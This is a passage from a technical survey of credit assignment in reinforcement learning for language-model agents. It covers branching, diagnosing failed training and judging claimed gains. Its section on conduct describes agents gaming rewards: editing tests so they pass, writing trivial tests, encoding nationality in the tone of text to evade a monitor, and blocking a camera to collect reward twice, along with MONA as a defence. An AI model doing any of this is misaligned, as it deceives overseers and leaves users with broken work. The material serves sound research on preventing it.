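of them. With $\Delta^2 = 0.1$ and a million outcomes, the test can reach back about 110 steps if $\eta = 0.9$ but only 32 if $\eta = 0.7$.

Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), claims a smaller gap for training a verifier that recognises correct chains of reasoning. According to the thesis, learning from final answers takes about $n/\ln n$ times as many examples as learning from correctness labels on all $n$ steps, which is 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100. The claim assumes that models can reach the same answers by different intermediate steps, which is usually true.

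The proof doesn't support these figures. Its printed upper bound on the error with step labels and lower bound without them differ only in a logarithm. The longer proof in the appendix is even weaker, since its bounds would allow step labels to do worse than having none. The thesis also reports a measured ratio of 4.8 on mathematics problems with 14.3 steps on average, where the formula gives 5.4. That is some evidence for a gap of about five, but a measurement at one average length can't show how the gap grows with the number of steps.

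### Why the bounds don't contradict each other

The results concern different tasks and different kinds of step-level information.

| Result | Task | Step-level information | Extra cost of having only outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Find a good policy from well-covered data | Rewards that add up to the outcome | At most polynomial in the number of turns |
| Chen and colleagues, algorithm | Find a good policy by exploring, with bounded coverability | Rewards that add up to the outcome | At most polynomial |
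| Chen and colleagues, counterexample | Find one of exponentially many actions | Rewards that add up to the outcome | Exponential in the dimension |
| Emadi | Detect the effect of one early step | Whether each step is valid | Exponential in the distance to the outcome |
| Guo | Learn to recognise correct chains | Whether each step is correct | $n/\ln n$, claimed but not proved |

In the secret-direction task, no dataset can cover the exponentially many first actions well, so coverability is also exponential. The algorithm's guarantee therefore allows it to need exponentially many samples, and the two theorems are consistent. If Guo's ratio is correct, it would be polynomial and so also consistent with the bound for recorded data, although it concerns verifiers rather than policies.

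Emadi's result and that of Jia and colleagues require different accuracy, which explains their difference better than Emadi's own explanation, that coverage worsens exponentially with length. Coverage can't be the whole explanation, because a chain with two states can have good coverage while its outcome still reveals little about early steps. For a binary outcome, a remaining difference of $\eta^k\Delta^2$ means the step changes the success rate by at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{\eta^k\Delta^2}$. With a million outcomes, any step beyond the critical horizon changes it by less than 0.05 percentage points. A learner can miss such a step's effect and still find a nearly optimal policy, unless many small effects add up.

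The bound is also less restrictive than it first appears, because the effects of some early mistakes don't fade much. If an agent deletes a file that it needs and can't recover, its chance of success drops to zero. Without that mistake, it would still have a 55% chance of success after 60 more turns, even if each turn carried a 1% risk of an equally fatal error. The bound also applies only to tests that ignore the states between the early step and the final result. Methods that use those states, such as GRAFT, don't have to detect the early step's effect in the final result.

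If the trainer fixes the complete state and samples 500 continuations independently, their outcomes are 500 independent samples of that state's value. Emadi says that sampling more rollouts from one starting point helps little because their outcomes are correlated. With a correlation of 0.2, even 500 rollouts would be worth only about five independent ones. But this applies to estimating an average over many tasks, where outcomes from the same task are correlated because they share its difficulty.

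### Trying another action from the same state

A trainer who wants to know what a turn caused has to compare it with something. Zhang defines the effect of action $a$ relative to a reference action $a'$, which may come from a distribution $q$, and a protocol $\rho$:

$$\Delta(a;\, q, \rho) = \mathbb{E}\big[R \mid z, a, \rho\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[R \mid z, a' \sim q, \rho\big]$$

The protocol specifies which policy continues afterwards, how many turns it has, how the checker scores the result, and how random events occur. As with step-level pairs, two branches that start from the same restored state and follow this protocol give an unbiased estimate of $\Delta$. Using the same random numbers in both branches can reduce noise without introducing bias.

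If $q$ is the current policy and the same policy continues, $\Delta$ is the advantage. Other choices of $q$ or the continuing policy define other quantities, and even the sign can differ. In the archive example, opening the archive instead of the summary has an effect of $0.1 - 0.6 = -0.5$ if $\mu$ continues. If the agent always chooses the right follow-up, the effect is $1 - 0.6 = +0.4$. Both numbers are correct, so calling a turn good or bad is incomplete without specifying the policy that continues after it.

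An unbiased estimate can still require many samples. The earlier upper limit on the effect of a typical turn in a 60-turn task was 0.065. To measure an effect of that size with a standard error half as large, a trainer would need about 470 pairs of continuations for that one turn.

### Two worlds with the same logs

If the trainer can't restore the state, even unlimited logs may not be enough to determine whether an action helps. Zhang proves this with an example in which a hidden variable $Z$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The recorded history is always the same, the logged action always equals $Z$, and every attempt succeeds.

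For a concrete version, suppose that the logs come from human support staff. They can see whether a customer's account is locked, but the transcript doesn't include it. They reset the password if the account is locked and leave it alone otherwise, and every customer ends up satisfied. What would have happened after the other action is unknown, and two worlds fill in the gap differently:

| Account | Logged action and outcome | Other action in world A | Other action in world B |
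|---|---|---|---|
| Locked ($Z=1$) | Reset, success | No reset, failure | No reset, success |
| Unlocked ($Z=0$) | No reset, success | Reset, success | Reset, failure |

In world A, a reset changes failure into success for locked accounts and makes no difference to unlocked ones. Its average effect is

$$\tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = +\tfrac12$$

In world B, locked accounts didn't need the reset, and a reset breaks unlocked ones:

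$$\tfrac12(1-1) + \tfrac12(0-1) = -\tfrac12$$

An agent that can't see the lock should always reset in world A and never in world B. But the two worlds produce identical logs, so no critic or other estimator can distinguish them using the history, action and outcome, however large the dataset.

The problem disappears if the agent chooses actions using only the recorded history. Its choice is then unrelated to the lock, as in a randomised trial. If it resets half of the time, resets succeed more often than non-resets in world A and less often in world B. Ordinary on-policy training therefore avoids the problem, but training on demonstrations or logs from better-informed agents doesn't. The problem can return if the trainer groups turns using less information than the agent saw, because an earlier event left out of the grouping may then affect both the agent's choice and the outcome.

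### Grades of evidence

Zhang distinguishes four kinds of evidence that a credit score can rest on, listed here from strongest to weakest:

| Evidence | Basis | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Restored branches | The trainer runs both actions from the same state | The restore misses something, or there are too few continuations |
| Matched logs | Different actions occurred in states that look the same | A hidden factor affected both the choice and the outcome, or one action never occurs |
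| Imagined alternatives | A model simulates what another action would have led to | The simulation differs from the real environment |
| Predictions | A score forecasts success or correlates with it | The score tracks something that accompanies success without causing it |

Branched rollouts such as those in Tree-GRPO can provide the top grade of evidence when the document collection is fixed, but only about the turn where the branches split. Comparing logged actions taken in matched states supports a causal claim if nothing unrecorded influenced both the action and the result, and if each action being compared sometimes occurs in the matched state. Critic estimates, judge ratings and hindsight scores count as predictions by default.

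The grades limit what a trainer can claim about a turn, but they don't rank methods by how well they train a model. A critic that serves only as a baseline needs no causal interpretation, and an accurate one can be more useful than two noisy branches. If restoring states is possible but slow, a sensible compromise is to branch at a small sample of turns and check whether the faster score agrees with the effects measured there.

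### Why sending the text back isn't a restore

Even for a task without an external environment, restoring the text does not fully restore the state. While a model writes, the inference software stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens. Trainers usually branch by sending the text back as a new prompt, so the software recomputes these results and may get slightly different values. This happens because computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions slightly affects the sum. The order depends on which other requests are in the batch and on whether the software is reading a prompt or generating text. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the continuations then diverge.

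*Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) compared the credit computed from a model's stored results with the credit computed after sending the text back to the model, using grade-school math problems. At tokens where the model had nearly chosen something else, the experiment forced each of the two candidates, sampled four continuations of each, and took the difference in accuracy as the credit. It did this three times with the same random seeds, twice from the stored results and once after sending the text back.

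In the main test, credit changed between positive, zero and negative at 33.8% of the 636 tokens where at least one of the three runs gave a nonzero estimate. Repeating the run from stored results changed it at 15.1% of them. Across six setups, sending the text back added 14 to 28 percentage points. Using software that always adds numbers in the same order removed every difference between the three runs.

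These figures are less serious than they sound because sending the text back seems to add random noise, which averages out in a training update. Only 3.9% of the estimates changed sign, and there was no clear shift in the average. With four continuations per choice, a new random seed would presumably change many of the estimates as well. This noise matters more when a method selects individual tokens. Matteson selected those with a credit of at least 0.5 in either direction. The selections before and after sending the text back shared 68% of their combined tokens, compared with 84% for two runs from stored results.

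Stored results don't restore an agent's environment, so Zhang recommends that researchers state whether they restored the text, the stored results or the environment. Repeating some branches with the same action shows how much of a measured difference is noise. If identical branches differ in outcome as often as branches with different actions, the comparison hasn't yet detected an effect of the action.

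## Finding out why training fails

A low success rate rarely shows why training is failing. The table pairs each common symptom with a likely cause and a measurement that can confirm it. Most measurements need only data the trainer already has, but part of the last one needs restored states.

| What the trainer sees | Likely cause | What to measure | Remedies to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward stays flat | Most groups are silent | The shares of all-failed and all-successful groups | Tasks of a better difficulty, filtering, resampling, partial credit |
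| The agent writes much the same thing on every task | Training has reinforced a template | Reward spread within groups, entropy, gradient norm, and how well the reasoning identifies its own prompt | Updates only on prompts with mixed outcomes, a weaker drift penalty |
| Turn-level credit does no better than GRPO | Few turns have a usable comparison | The share of turns without a match, and the share whose matches all had the same outcome | Cleaner state descriptions, branching, credit from the next state's value |
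| Turn rewards rise but success doesn't | The agent exploits the turn reward | Turn rewards in failed rollouts over time | Limits on repeated credit, more verified outcomes |
| Success rises but conduct worsens | Bad conduct earns reward | Violations in successes and failures, and success after replacing a violation | A stricter outcome check, approval of single turns |

### The reward stays flat

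If the reward doesn't move, the trainer should count the groups in which every rollout failed and, separately, those in which every rollout succeeded. Many all-successful groups mean that the tasks are too easy, which harder tasks will fix. All-failed groups are more difficult to deal with. *TSPO* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7B model to answer questions with a search engine, using five rollouts per question, and at least 40% of the groups failed completely throughout training. Most of the growth in all-successful groups came from mixed ones, so the model was mainly improving on questions it could already answer some of the time. If both counts are low and the reward is still flat, the cause is probably something else, such as the learning rate or a faulty checker.

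Filtering removes silent groups from the update. Their credits are zero, but without filtering, the penalty for drift and any bonus for entropy (the randomness of the model's output) would still change the model, though not towards solving the task. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts by the variance of their rewards and measured the gradient from the reward separately from the gradient from the penalty and bonus. The reward gradient grew with the variance, while the other stayed about the same.

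The filter ranks the prompts in a batch by reward variance and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for a set share of the total variance, such as 90%. With PPO and a 3B model, filtering raised the best success rate from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on FrozenLake. With GRPO, the rate rose from 12.1% to 21.1% on Sokoban but fell from 70.9% to 67.9% on FrozenLake. Differences of a few points mean little, because the paper elsewhere reports 23.6% rather than 28.9% for what appears to be the same filtered PPO setting on Sokoban. Filtering also shortened each training step by 26% to 41%, because fewer groups were used to compute the gradient.

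A single batch gives some idea of whether filtering will help. Wang, Gui and colleagues compute the variance of rewards for each prompt, then divide the standard deviation of these variances by their mean. This ratio was about 1.2 to 1.3 in two Sokoban settings where filtering helped, and 0.33 in a FrozenLake setting where it lowered performance by five points. With only three settings, this supports a rule of thumb at most.

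With binary rewards, a strict variance filter can also discard most of the training signal from the hardest tasks. A group with one success in eight attempts has a reward variance of 0.11, compared with 0.25 for an evenly split group, so it is among the first mixed groups the filter drops. When the model solves a task 5% of the time, 83% of the mixed groups of eight have exactly one success.

Resampling, as in DAPO, takes 2.5 times as many rollouts if 60% of groups provide no training signal. Neither filtering nor resampling helps with a task that the model never solves.

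Partial credit can help there. Ma and colleagues reward a failed rollout for finding the correct answer even if the agent then doesn't use it. If the answer first appears in the search results at turn $t^*$, the reward for turn $t$ is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer is correct} \\ \alpha & \text{if it is wrong and } t \le t^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. The trainer compares each turn's reward with those of the same-numbered turns in the other rollouts. Such near misses were common: of 41,621 failed rollouts on test questions, 62% had retrieved the answer.

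On four multi-hop test sets, a 3B model averaged 25.4% with GRPO's credit and 30.0% when all-failed groups received partial credit. Extending partial credit to every group gave 29.5%, so nearly all of the benefit came from groups that would otherwise have provided no learning signal. But almost two thirds of the 4.6-point gain came from Bamboogle, where the model got 15 more of the 125 questions right.

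Like the search reward that Zeng and colleagues used, this credit depends on a known answer, so some of the gain over GRPO may come from that extra information. The method also has the odd side effect of slightly favouring slow searches. Suppose two failed rollouts find the answer, one at turn 2 and the other at turn 4. Their rewards are equal at turns 1 and 2, but the slower rollout has the higher reward at turns 3 and 4.

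### The agent repeats itself

Training a model on its own rollouts can narrow its behaviour to a few phrases and moves that earned reward early on. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this the "echo trap" in *RAGEN*. They trained 0.5B models on Sokoban, FrozenLake and Bandit, a one-turn choice between two options with random payoffs. On Bandit and Sokoban, performance improved and then collapsed under both PPO and GRPO. The model's reasoning on Bandit was varied early in training, but later it wrote nearly the same text every time.

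The spread of rewards within groups often fell before training collapsed. With PPO on FrozenLake, it dropped sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. On Sokoban, the two fell together near step 10, so the drop gave no advance warning. Spikes in the gradient norm came later, and runs were unlikely to recover after them. Entropy declined smoothly in healthy runs, while sudden rises or erratic changes often accompanied a collapse.

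A shrinking spread isn't necessarily a bad sign, because it also shrinks when the model learns to solve every task. Comparing it with the overall success rate $p$ helps to separate the two cases. If $p_x$ is the success rate on task $x$, then with binary rewards

$$p(1-p) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[p_x(1-p_x)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_x(p_x)$$

The first term on the right is the average variance within tasks. If it approaches zero while the overall success rate stays at 50%, the model must be always solving about half of the tasks and always failing the rest. A fixed routine could produce that pattern, whereas a model that was still learning would have more tasks that it solves only some of the time.

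Training only on the prompts with the widest spread delayed or prevented the collapse. With PPO on FrozenLake, keeping 75% of the rollouts extended stable training from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping 50% avoided the collapse. Filtering helped GRPO less. Removing the drift penalty and raising the upper clipping limit also extended stable training. Wang, Wang and colleagues used small models and at most five turns, so the thresholds may not apply to long tasks.

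Entropy turned out to be an unreliable alarm. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues describe "template collapse", in which the reasoning stays varied for each prompt but no longer depends on which prompt it is. They split the entropy of the reasoning $Z$ into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

Here $X$ is everything the model has in context, and $Z$ is its reasoning. Ordinary entropy monitoring tracks $H(Z \mid X)$, which measures how varied the reasoning is for a given context. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning reveals about the context.

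To estimate the mutual information, the trainer computes the probability of each piece of reasoning under every prompt in the batch. It then checks how often the prompt that produced the reasoning gives it the highest probability. With eight prompts, a rate near 12.5% is no better than chance and means the reasoning has become generic. In the experiments, this rate fell well before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Strengthening the entropy bonus mostly added variety without making the reasoning depend more on the prompt.

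Across runs, the best version of the mutual-information score had only a moderate rank correlation with success (0.39), while the correlations for the entropy measures ranged from −0.11 to −0.14. When the trainer kept every prompt but only the rollouts with the highest and lowest rewards, success on Sokoban rose from 12.9% to 16.8% even though the score fell from 0.83 to 0.20. A low score is therefore a good reason to read some rollouts, but the score is a poor training target.

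Experiments give some support to the proposed cause, that the drift penalty and entropy bonus dominate updates with little reward signal. Training only on the quarter of prompts with the highest reward variance gave a success rate of 21.1%, compared with 11.0% for the lowest quarter. But reward variance also includes luck. When Wang, Gui and colleagues made FrozenLake's moves more random, filtering kept a clear advantage up to 50% randomness, but the advantage disappeared at 80% to 100%.

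### Turn-level credit is noisy

If a method such as GiGPO does no better than GRPO, a useful check is to count the turns whose anchor state occurs only once and those whose matches all had the same return, because comparing returns gives neither kind any credit. Fan and Liu (2026), in *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, counted both kinds together, using groups whose recent histories also had to match, and found that comparison gave no credit to 33.7% of turns on WebShop and 44.5% on ALFWorld.

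Separate counts of states that occur only once and matching states with identical outcomes are more useful than a combined count, because the two problems have different fixes. The first requires cleaner state descriptions or branching. Better matching won't help with the second, which requires more rollouts or tasks of a more suitable difficulty.

The spread should be measured on outcomes before discounting. Suppose two successful rollouts pass through the same state, one 10 turns before the end and the other 12. With a discount of 0.95, their returns are 0.60 and 0.54. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives them credits of +1 and −1, the same as a success and a failure would receive. The group teaches the agent only to finish sooner, even though the spread in discounted returns makes it look informative.

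Fan and Liu's method, ProGPO, adds credit for the change in estimated state value, much as GRAFT does. This reduced the share of turns without any credit to 22.3% on WebShop and 33.1% on ALFWorld, so it reached only a third of the affected turns on one and a quarter on the other. In matched runs with a 1.5B model and three seeds, these were the success rates in percent:

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
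|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75.8 ± 1.0 | 56.8 ± 2.3 |
| GiGPO | 85.5 ± 1.3 | 67.6 ± 2.2 |
| HGPO | 87.8 ± 1.3 | 65.6 ± 2.5 |
| ProGPO | 90.1 ± 1.1 | 71.5 ± 3.0 |

The value estimates have a weakness that a trainer could miss. ProGPO averages estimates from groups that match on shorter and longer histories, and weights a group of $n$ turns with return variance $\sigma^2$ by

$$w = \frac{n}{\sigma^2 + 0.001}$$

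With rewards of 0 and 1 and no discount, a group of two turns that both led to failure gets a weight of 2,000, while a group of eight turns with four successes gets about 30. The two outcomes in the smaller group may well match by chance, yet that group counts more than 60 times as much as the larger one. Raising the minimum group size or the constant in the denominator would reduce this problem.

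### Turn rewards rise but success does not

A turn reward lets the agent earn reward without completing the task. If turn rewards keep rising while verified success stays flat or falls, the agent has probably learned to collect them without making progress. Tracking the turn rewards of failed rollouts separately makes this easier to see. If those rewards are rising, reading the failed rollouts that earned the most will usually show what the agent is exploiting.

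The way a trainer combines step rewards can make a flawed solution score higher than a correct one. Suppose a process reward model gives 0.9 to a sound step and −0.8 to a wrong one. If the trainer adds the rewards, a correct solution with two sound steps scores 1.8, while a solution with one wrong step and five empty but harmless steps, which also get 0.9 each, scores 3.7. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes how a few high rewards can make up for a wrong step in this way. If the trainer instead scores each solution by its lowest step reward, the two solutions get 0.9 and −0.8, and adding harmless steps no longer raises the score.

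*Stop Summation* (2025) tested both rules on mathematics problems with a method called PURE. Training with summed rewards collapsed at step 25, even in a version that also checked final answers for problems with known answers. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and reached an average score of 49.3, about the same as the 48.3 from verified answers alone. But the minimum only delayed exploitation. At step 270, verified success fell sharply while the step rewards rose. Adding verified answers for 800 of the 8,000 problems reduced the exploitation and raised the average score to 53.3.

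The minimum rule would probably be too harsh for many agents, because one failed search would set the score for the whole rollout, even if the agent learned from it and recovered. Telescoping credits are a better fit because they give no extra credit for repetition.

*Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses another safeguard. The method, SCPO, compares a failed rollout with a successful one from the same group and gives extra credit to turns in the failed rollout that resemble turns in the successful one. Each turn of the successful rollout can be used for this credit only once, and the matches must move forward through that rollout. Without these rules, an agent could walk back and forth between two rooms and earn credit each time.

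Removing the rule lowered the success rate of a 1.5B model on ALFWorld from 93.7% to 90.1% overall, and from 90.9% to 77.8% on tasks that involve two objects. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to inflated rewards, which is plausible, but they don't report the turn rewards that would confirm it. The overall difference is also within the spread between seeds, and changing the order in which turns receive credit lowered the success rate almost as much. SCPO doesn't help when every rollout in a group fails, because it has no successful rollout to compare them with.

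### Success rises but conduct worsens

Outcome-only credit reinforces every turn of a successful rollout, including turns where the agent skipped a safety check, lied to a customer or broke a rule. If such turns are equally common in successes and failures, the reinforcement they receive is only noise, which more rollouts or better credit assignment will reduce.

Better credit assignment doesn't help when the bad turn really does raise the reward. Suppose a coding agent can either fix the program, which passes the tests 40% of the time, or edit the tests, which always works. If it currently edits the tests 5% of the time, the state value is

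$$0.95 \times 0.4 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.43$$

Editing the tests has an advantage of +0.57, while fixing the program has an advantage of −0.03. These values are exact, so training with an exact critic would also reinforce cheating, with less noise than GRPO. Carelessness can be rewarded in the same way if skipping a check saves turns and the damage appears only after the task has ended.

To tell the two cases apart, the trainer needs a record of violations that isn't used to compute the reward. If violations are more common in successes than in failures on the same task, the reward may be encouraging them. A stronger test is to restore the state before a violation, substitute a permitted action and run the rest of the episode several times. If the success rate drops, the violation was contributing to the reward; otherwise, it probably just occurred alongside the actions that did.

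The simplest remedy is to count a violation as a failure, but this works only for violations that the checker detects. Training against a detector can also teach the agent to avoid detection. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a method that doesn't require the overseer to recognise the bad behaviour. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary training without a discount credits turn $t$ with all the reward from that turn onwards, whereas MONA uses only the immediate reward and an overseer's approval:

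$$\text{ordinary: } \sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t + r_t^{\text{approval}}$$

The overseer judges how useful each action looks for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to. The agent therefore gains nothing from setting up a trick that earns reward later, unless the overseer approves of the setup. If the environment rewards only the final outcome, approval is the only training signal for every turn except the last.

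Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases and then a program, and the trainer graded the program with those tests. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write valid but trivial tests. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better, hidden tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the programs were better.

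In the second setting, the same model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, and swapping the nationality in an application greatly reduced the model's score. When the model was trained with MONA, its decisions didn't depend on nationality. A monitor penalised mentions of nationality, but the result was much the same when the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty. The monitor therefore probably didn't cause the model to encode nationality in tone.

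The third setting was a small gridworld in which the agent could block a camera and then collect a reward twice. An agent trained with MONA didn't learn to do this, but agents trained with a long enough horizon did. This was the only test with more than two steps, so the experiments don't show how well MONA works for a language-model agent over dozens of turns.

The approval must not depend on outcomes. In the loan task, the researchers also had a frozen model make the decision from the agent's summary, and used the quality of that decision as the approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. Most turn-level credit would be unsuitable as approval for the same reason, because value estimates, branched continuations and hindsight scores all depend on what happened later.

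MONA also makes the agent less capable, because it prevents the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, along with the bad ones. It doesn't stop tricks that fit into a single turn, such as writing a program that hard-codes the expected test outputs. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought the systems of the time probably didn't need MONA and recommended better monitoring first.

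*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the gridworld's exact approval with a learned one. Two classifiers estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended or cheating behaviour, and the approval was the difference between their estimates. In the best run, the agent never cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under exact approval. The 99.9% figure and the 91.5% cheating rate for ordinary training both come from data that the original team released.

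Heath trained mostly with a single seed and for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that rarely completes the task has few chances to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Longer runs could show whether the agent becomes more capable under learned approval, and whether it then starts to cheat.

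## Judging a claim that one method is better

In the original GiGPO experiments, a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model trained with PPO solved 54.4% of ALFWorld tasks. *SALT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.5% for the same model, also trained with PPO. The 29-point difference is more than twice GiGPO's gain over GRPO in the original experiments, so the choice of baseline result can matter more than the method being tested.

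### One method, many scores

The table collects some success rates for this model, with ALFWorld first and WebShop second:

| Experiments | PPO | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GiGPO paper | 54.4 / 51.5 | 72.8 / 56.8 | 86.7 / 65.0 |
| Li and colleagues (SALT) | 83.5 / 72.6 | 81.8 / 72.2 | – |
| Fan and Liu (ProGPO) | – | 75.8 / 56.8 | 85.5 / 67.6 |
| Zhu and colleagues (GAGPO) | – | – / 66.4 | – / 62.5 |
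| He and colleagues (HGPO), two-turn memory | – | – | 90.2 / 66.5 |
| He and colleagues (HGPO), four-turn memory | – | – | 93.3 / 73.2 |

The ranking also changes. On ALFWorld, PPO is far behind GRPO in the first row but two points ahead in the second. In the SALT experiments with the 7B model, PPO is 13 points ahead. Some of the variation has known causes, such as the agent's memory. In the AdaStep experiments, Wang and colleagues also raised WebShop's limit from 15 turns to 30, so their scores aren't comparable with the others.

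Agreement between papers can mislead too, because many copy their baseline scores from earlier work. *Gated-BEPO* (2026), *SAPO* (2026) and the T2SPO paper by Zhang and colleagues all repeat the original GiGPO result on ALFWorld, 86.7 ± 1.7, so they don't independently confirm it. *RELACE* (2026) takes its GiGPO scores from *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026), and these are higher, at 90.9% and 94.3% in the two sets of results. Gains over GiGPO in *RELACE* and *Gated-BEPO* are therefore not directly comparable. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a single GiGPO row that combines the divided version's ALFWorld score with the undivided version's WebShop score. This favors the baseline, since each is the better of the two versions' scores, but no single version of GiGPO achieved both.

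### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The new method and its baseline should share the same starting model, prompts, tasks, memory, turn limit, group size, optimiser, number of updates and rule for choosing a checkpoint. This is hard to guarantee when the baseline scores are copied from someone else's runs. *Gated-BEPO* changes only the advantage estimator, but its baseline scores are copied, so any other difference between the two sets of runs could also affect the comparison.

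Using identical hyperparameters can also favor one method. Adding a second credit to GRPO's strengthens the reward signal relative to the drift penalty, so the best penalty for one method may be wrong for the other. Giving each method the same number of tuning runs is fairer, because tuning only the new method can produce a gain by itself. The spread between seeds for GiGPO on WebShop was 3.2 points. With that much noise, the best of six equally good settings would score about four points above their average.

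With three seeds per method and a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds, two averages have to differ by almost 7 points to pass a conventional 5% significance test. Many published gains over GiGPO are smaller than that.

### Rollouts, tokens and hours

*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) reports both tokens and time. Its method, PROVER, works on groups in which some rollouts, but fewer than half, succeed. A judge model compares the successes with the failures and picks a segment of up to four turns from one successful rollout. The trainer restores the states before and after the segment and samples eight continuations from each. If the continuations from the later state succeed more often, the trainer adds the difference in success rate to the segment's GRPO credit.

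They compared PROVER with SPO-tree, which branches rollouts in a preset pattern, and SPO-chain, which measures values at fixed points along successful rollouts. These are the costs per update with a 4B model:

| Method | ALFWorld tokens | ALFWorld minutes | Search tokens | Search minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 237,000 | 3.39 | 37,600 | 1.39 |
| SPO-tree | 153,200 | 7.18 | 63,400 | 4.65 |
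| SPO-chain | 421,200 | 6.73 | 72,300 | 4.77 |
| PROVER | 242,600 | 3.73 | 43,900 | 2.25 |

After 100 updates, GRPO reached 93.8% on ALFWorld and SPO-tree reached 92.3%. With the same number of tokens, SPO-tree could make 55% more updates than GRPO and might well score higher. In the same number of hours, it could make fewer than half as many updates as GRPO, probably because its branches have to wait for each other and for the environment to restore its state.

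PROVER's overhead also depends on the unit used to measure it. A qualifying group needs 16 continuations on top of its eight rollouts, which triples the number of samples. On the search task, PROVER generated only 17% more tokens than GRPO but took 62% longer, so GRPO could have made about 162 updates in the time PROVER took for 100.

Resampling creates a similar problem. *A²TGPO* (2026) points out that DAPO roughly triples the rollouts per update by replacing silent groups, so comparing it with other methods after equal numbers of updates favors DAPO. The most useful comparison gives each method the same amount of whatever resource limits training in practice, which is probably sandbox time for an agent with slow tools.

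### Better credit or more data

Tree sampling produces more rollouts for the same sampling budget, so a gain over GRPO may come from the larger group. To isolate the effect of credit assignment, an ablation has to keep the tree sampling and change only how the advantage is calculated, as Ji and colleagues did when they trained on trees with between-tree credit alone.

SALT is easy to compare with the methods it is added to because it doesn't alter the sampling. When several rollouts contain the same turn, reached through the same recent history, it gives each copy the average of their credits. Over three training runs, this raised GRPO's success rate on ALFWorld from 81.8% to 85.2% with the 1.5B model and from 72.5% to 77.8% with the 7B model. Adding SALT to RLOO raised the success rate by five points with the 1.5B model and eight with the 7B model. On WebShop, three of the four combinations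 of method and model size improved by 2.5 to 4.2 points, and RLOO with the 7B model got slightly worse.

Jung and colleagues tested whether extra sampling alone could explain PROVER's gain by giving GRPO as many extra rollouts as PROVER used. Averaged over three benchmarks, the 4B model scored 60.1% with ordinary GRPO, 59.8% with the extra rollouts and 64.4% with PROVER. When PROVER measured randomly chosen segments instead of those the judge chose, the average was 59.7%. The extra sampling therefore didn't help by itself, and the choice of segment seems to matter. However, the paper's error bars come from evaluating each trained model three times, so even a score like GiGPO's 97.01 ± 0.00 is little evidence of what a second training run would produce.

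Zhu and colleagues also changed only the turn-level credit in GAGPO, basing it on actual returns. Success on ALFWorld fell by 6.4 points with the 1.5B model and 4.4 with the 7B model. But the 1.5B model's WebShop result of 65.0 ± 3.2 and task score of 83.1 ± 1.6 exactly match the original GiGPO results, so that row may be a copied baseline rather than a new run.

### How often papers report these controls

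For the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang checked the full text of 42 papers on credit assignment:

| Reported in the paper | Papers out of 42 | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with credit for whole rollouts | 40 | 2 had none |
| Same model, data and budget | 19 | 21 matched some of these, 2 not applicable |
| Ablation of the credit component | 39 | 3 had none |
| Numerical cost of the credit method | 21 | 2 gave a proxy, 12 only a description, 6 nothing, 1 not applicable |
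| Uncertainty from repeated training | 10 | 7 repeated only the evaluation, 21 gave no uncertainty, 4 were unclear or used another test |

Nearly every paper has an ablation, but fewer than half fully match the budget and fewer than a quarter repeat the training. Only one of the 15 papers on reasoning repeated it, compared with nine of the 27 on agents. The sample isn't random, and the counts show only whether a control was present. Zhang's proposed checklist requires total GPU-hours but only recommends repeated seeds and a credit ablation. The last two seem more important for judging whether the credit assignment helped.

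### Testing the credit itself

A higher success rate is only indirect evidence that a method assigns credit better, because a method can also help by changing the size of the updates. A more direct test restores the state at random turns from held-out rollouts, tries several alternative messages at each, and measures how often each message leads to success, much as when building step-level DPO pairs. Within each turn, the method should give more credit to messages with higher measured success rates.

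Running the continuations in two separate batches shows how repeatable the measurement is. In Matteson's exact repeats, 9% to 23% of estimates disagreed between runs, depending on the setup. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) adds that resampling one step also redraws every random event after it, so a single changed outcome doesn't show that the step mattered.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, ran such a test on teams of language models that solve mathematics problems by passing messages. Their method, C3, is itself based on continuations. In a team of two, where one model plans and the other solves, they compared the rankings with a reference of 16 fresh continuations per message:

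| Source of the credit | Rank correlation with the reference |
|---|---|
| Critic trained on C3's rollouts | 0.29 |
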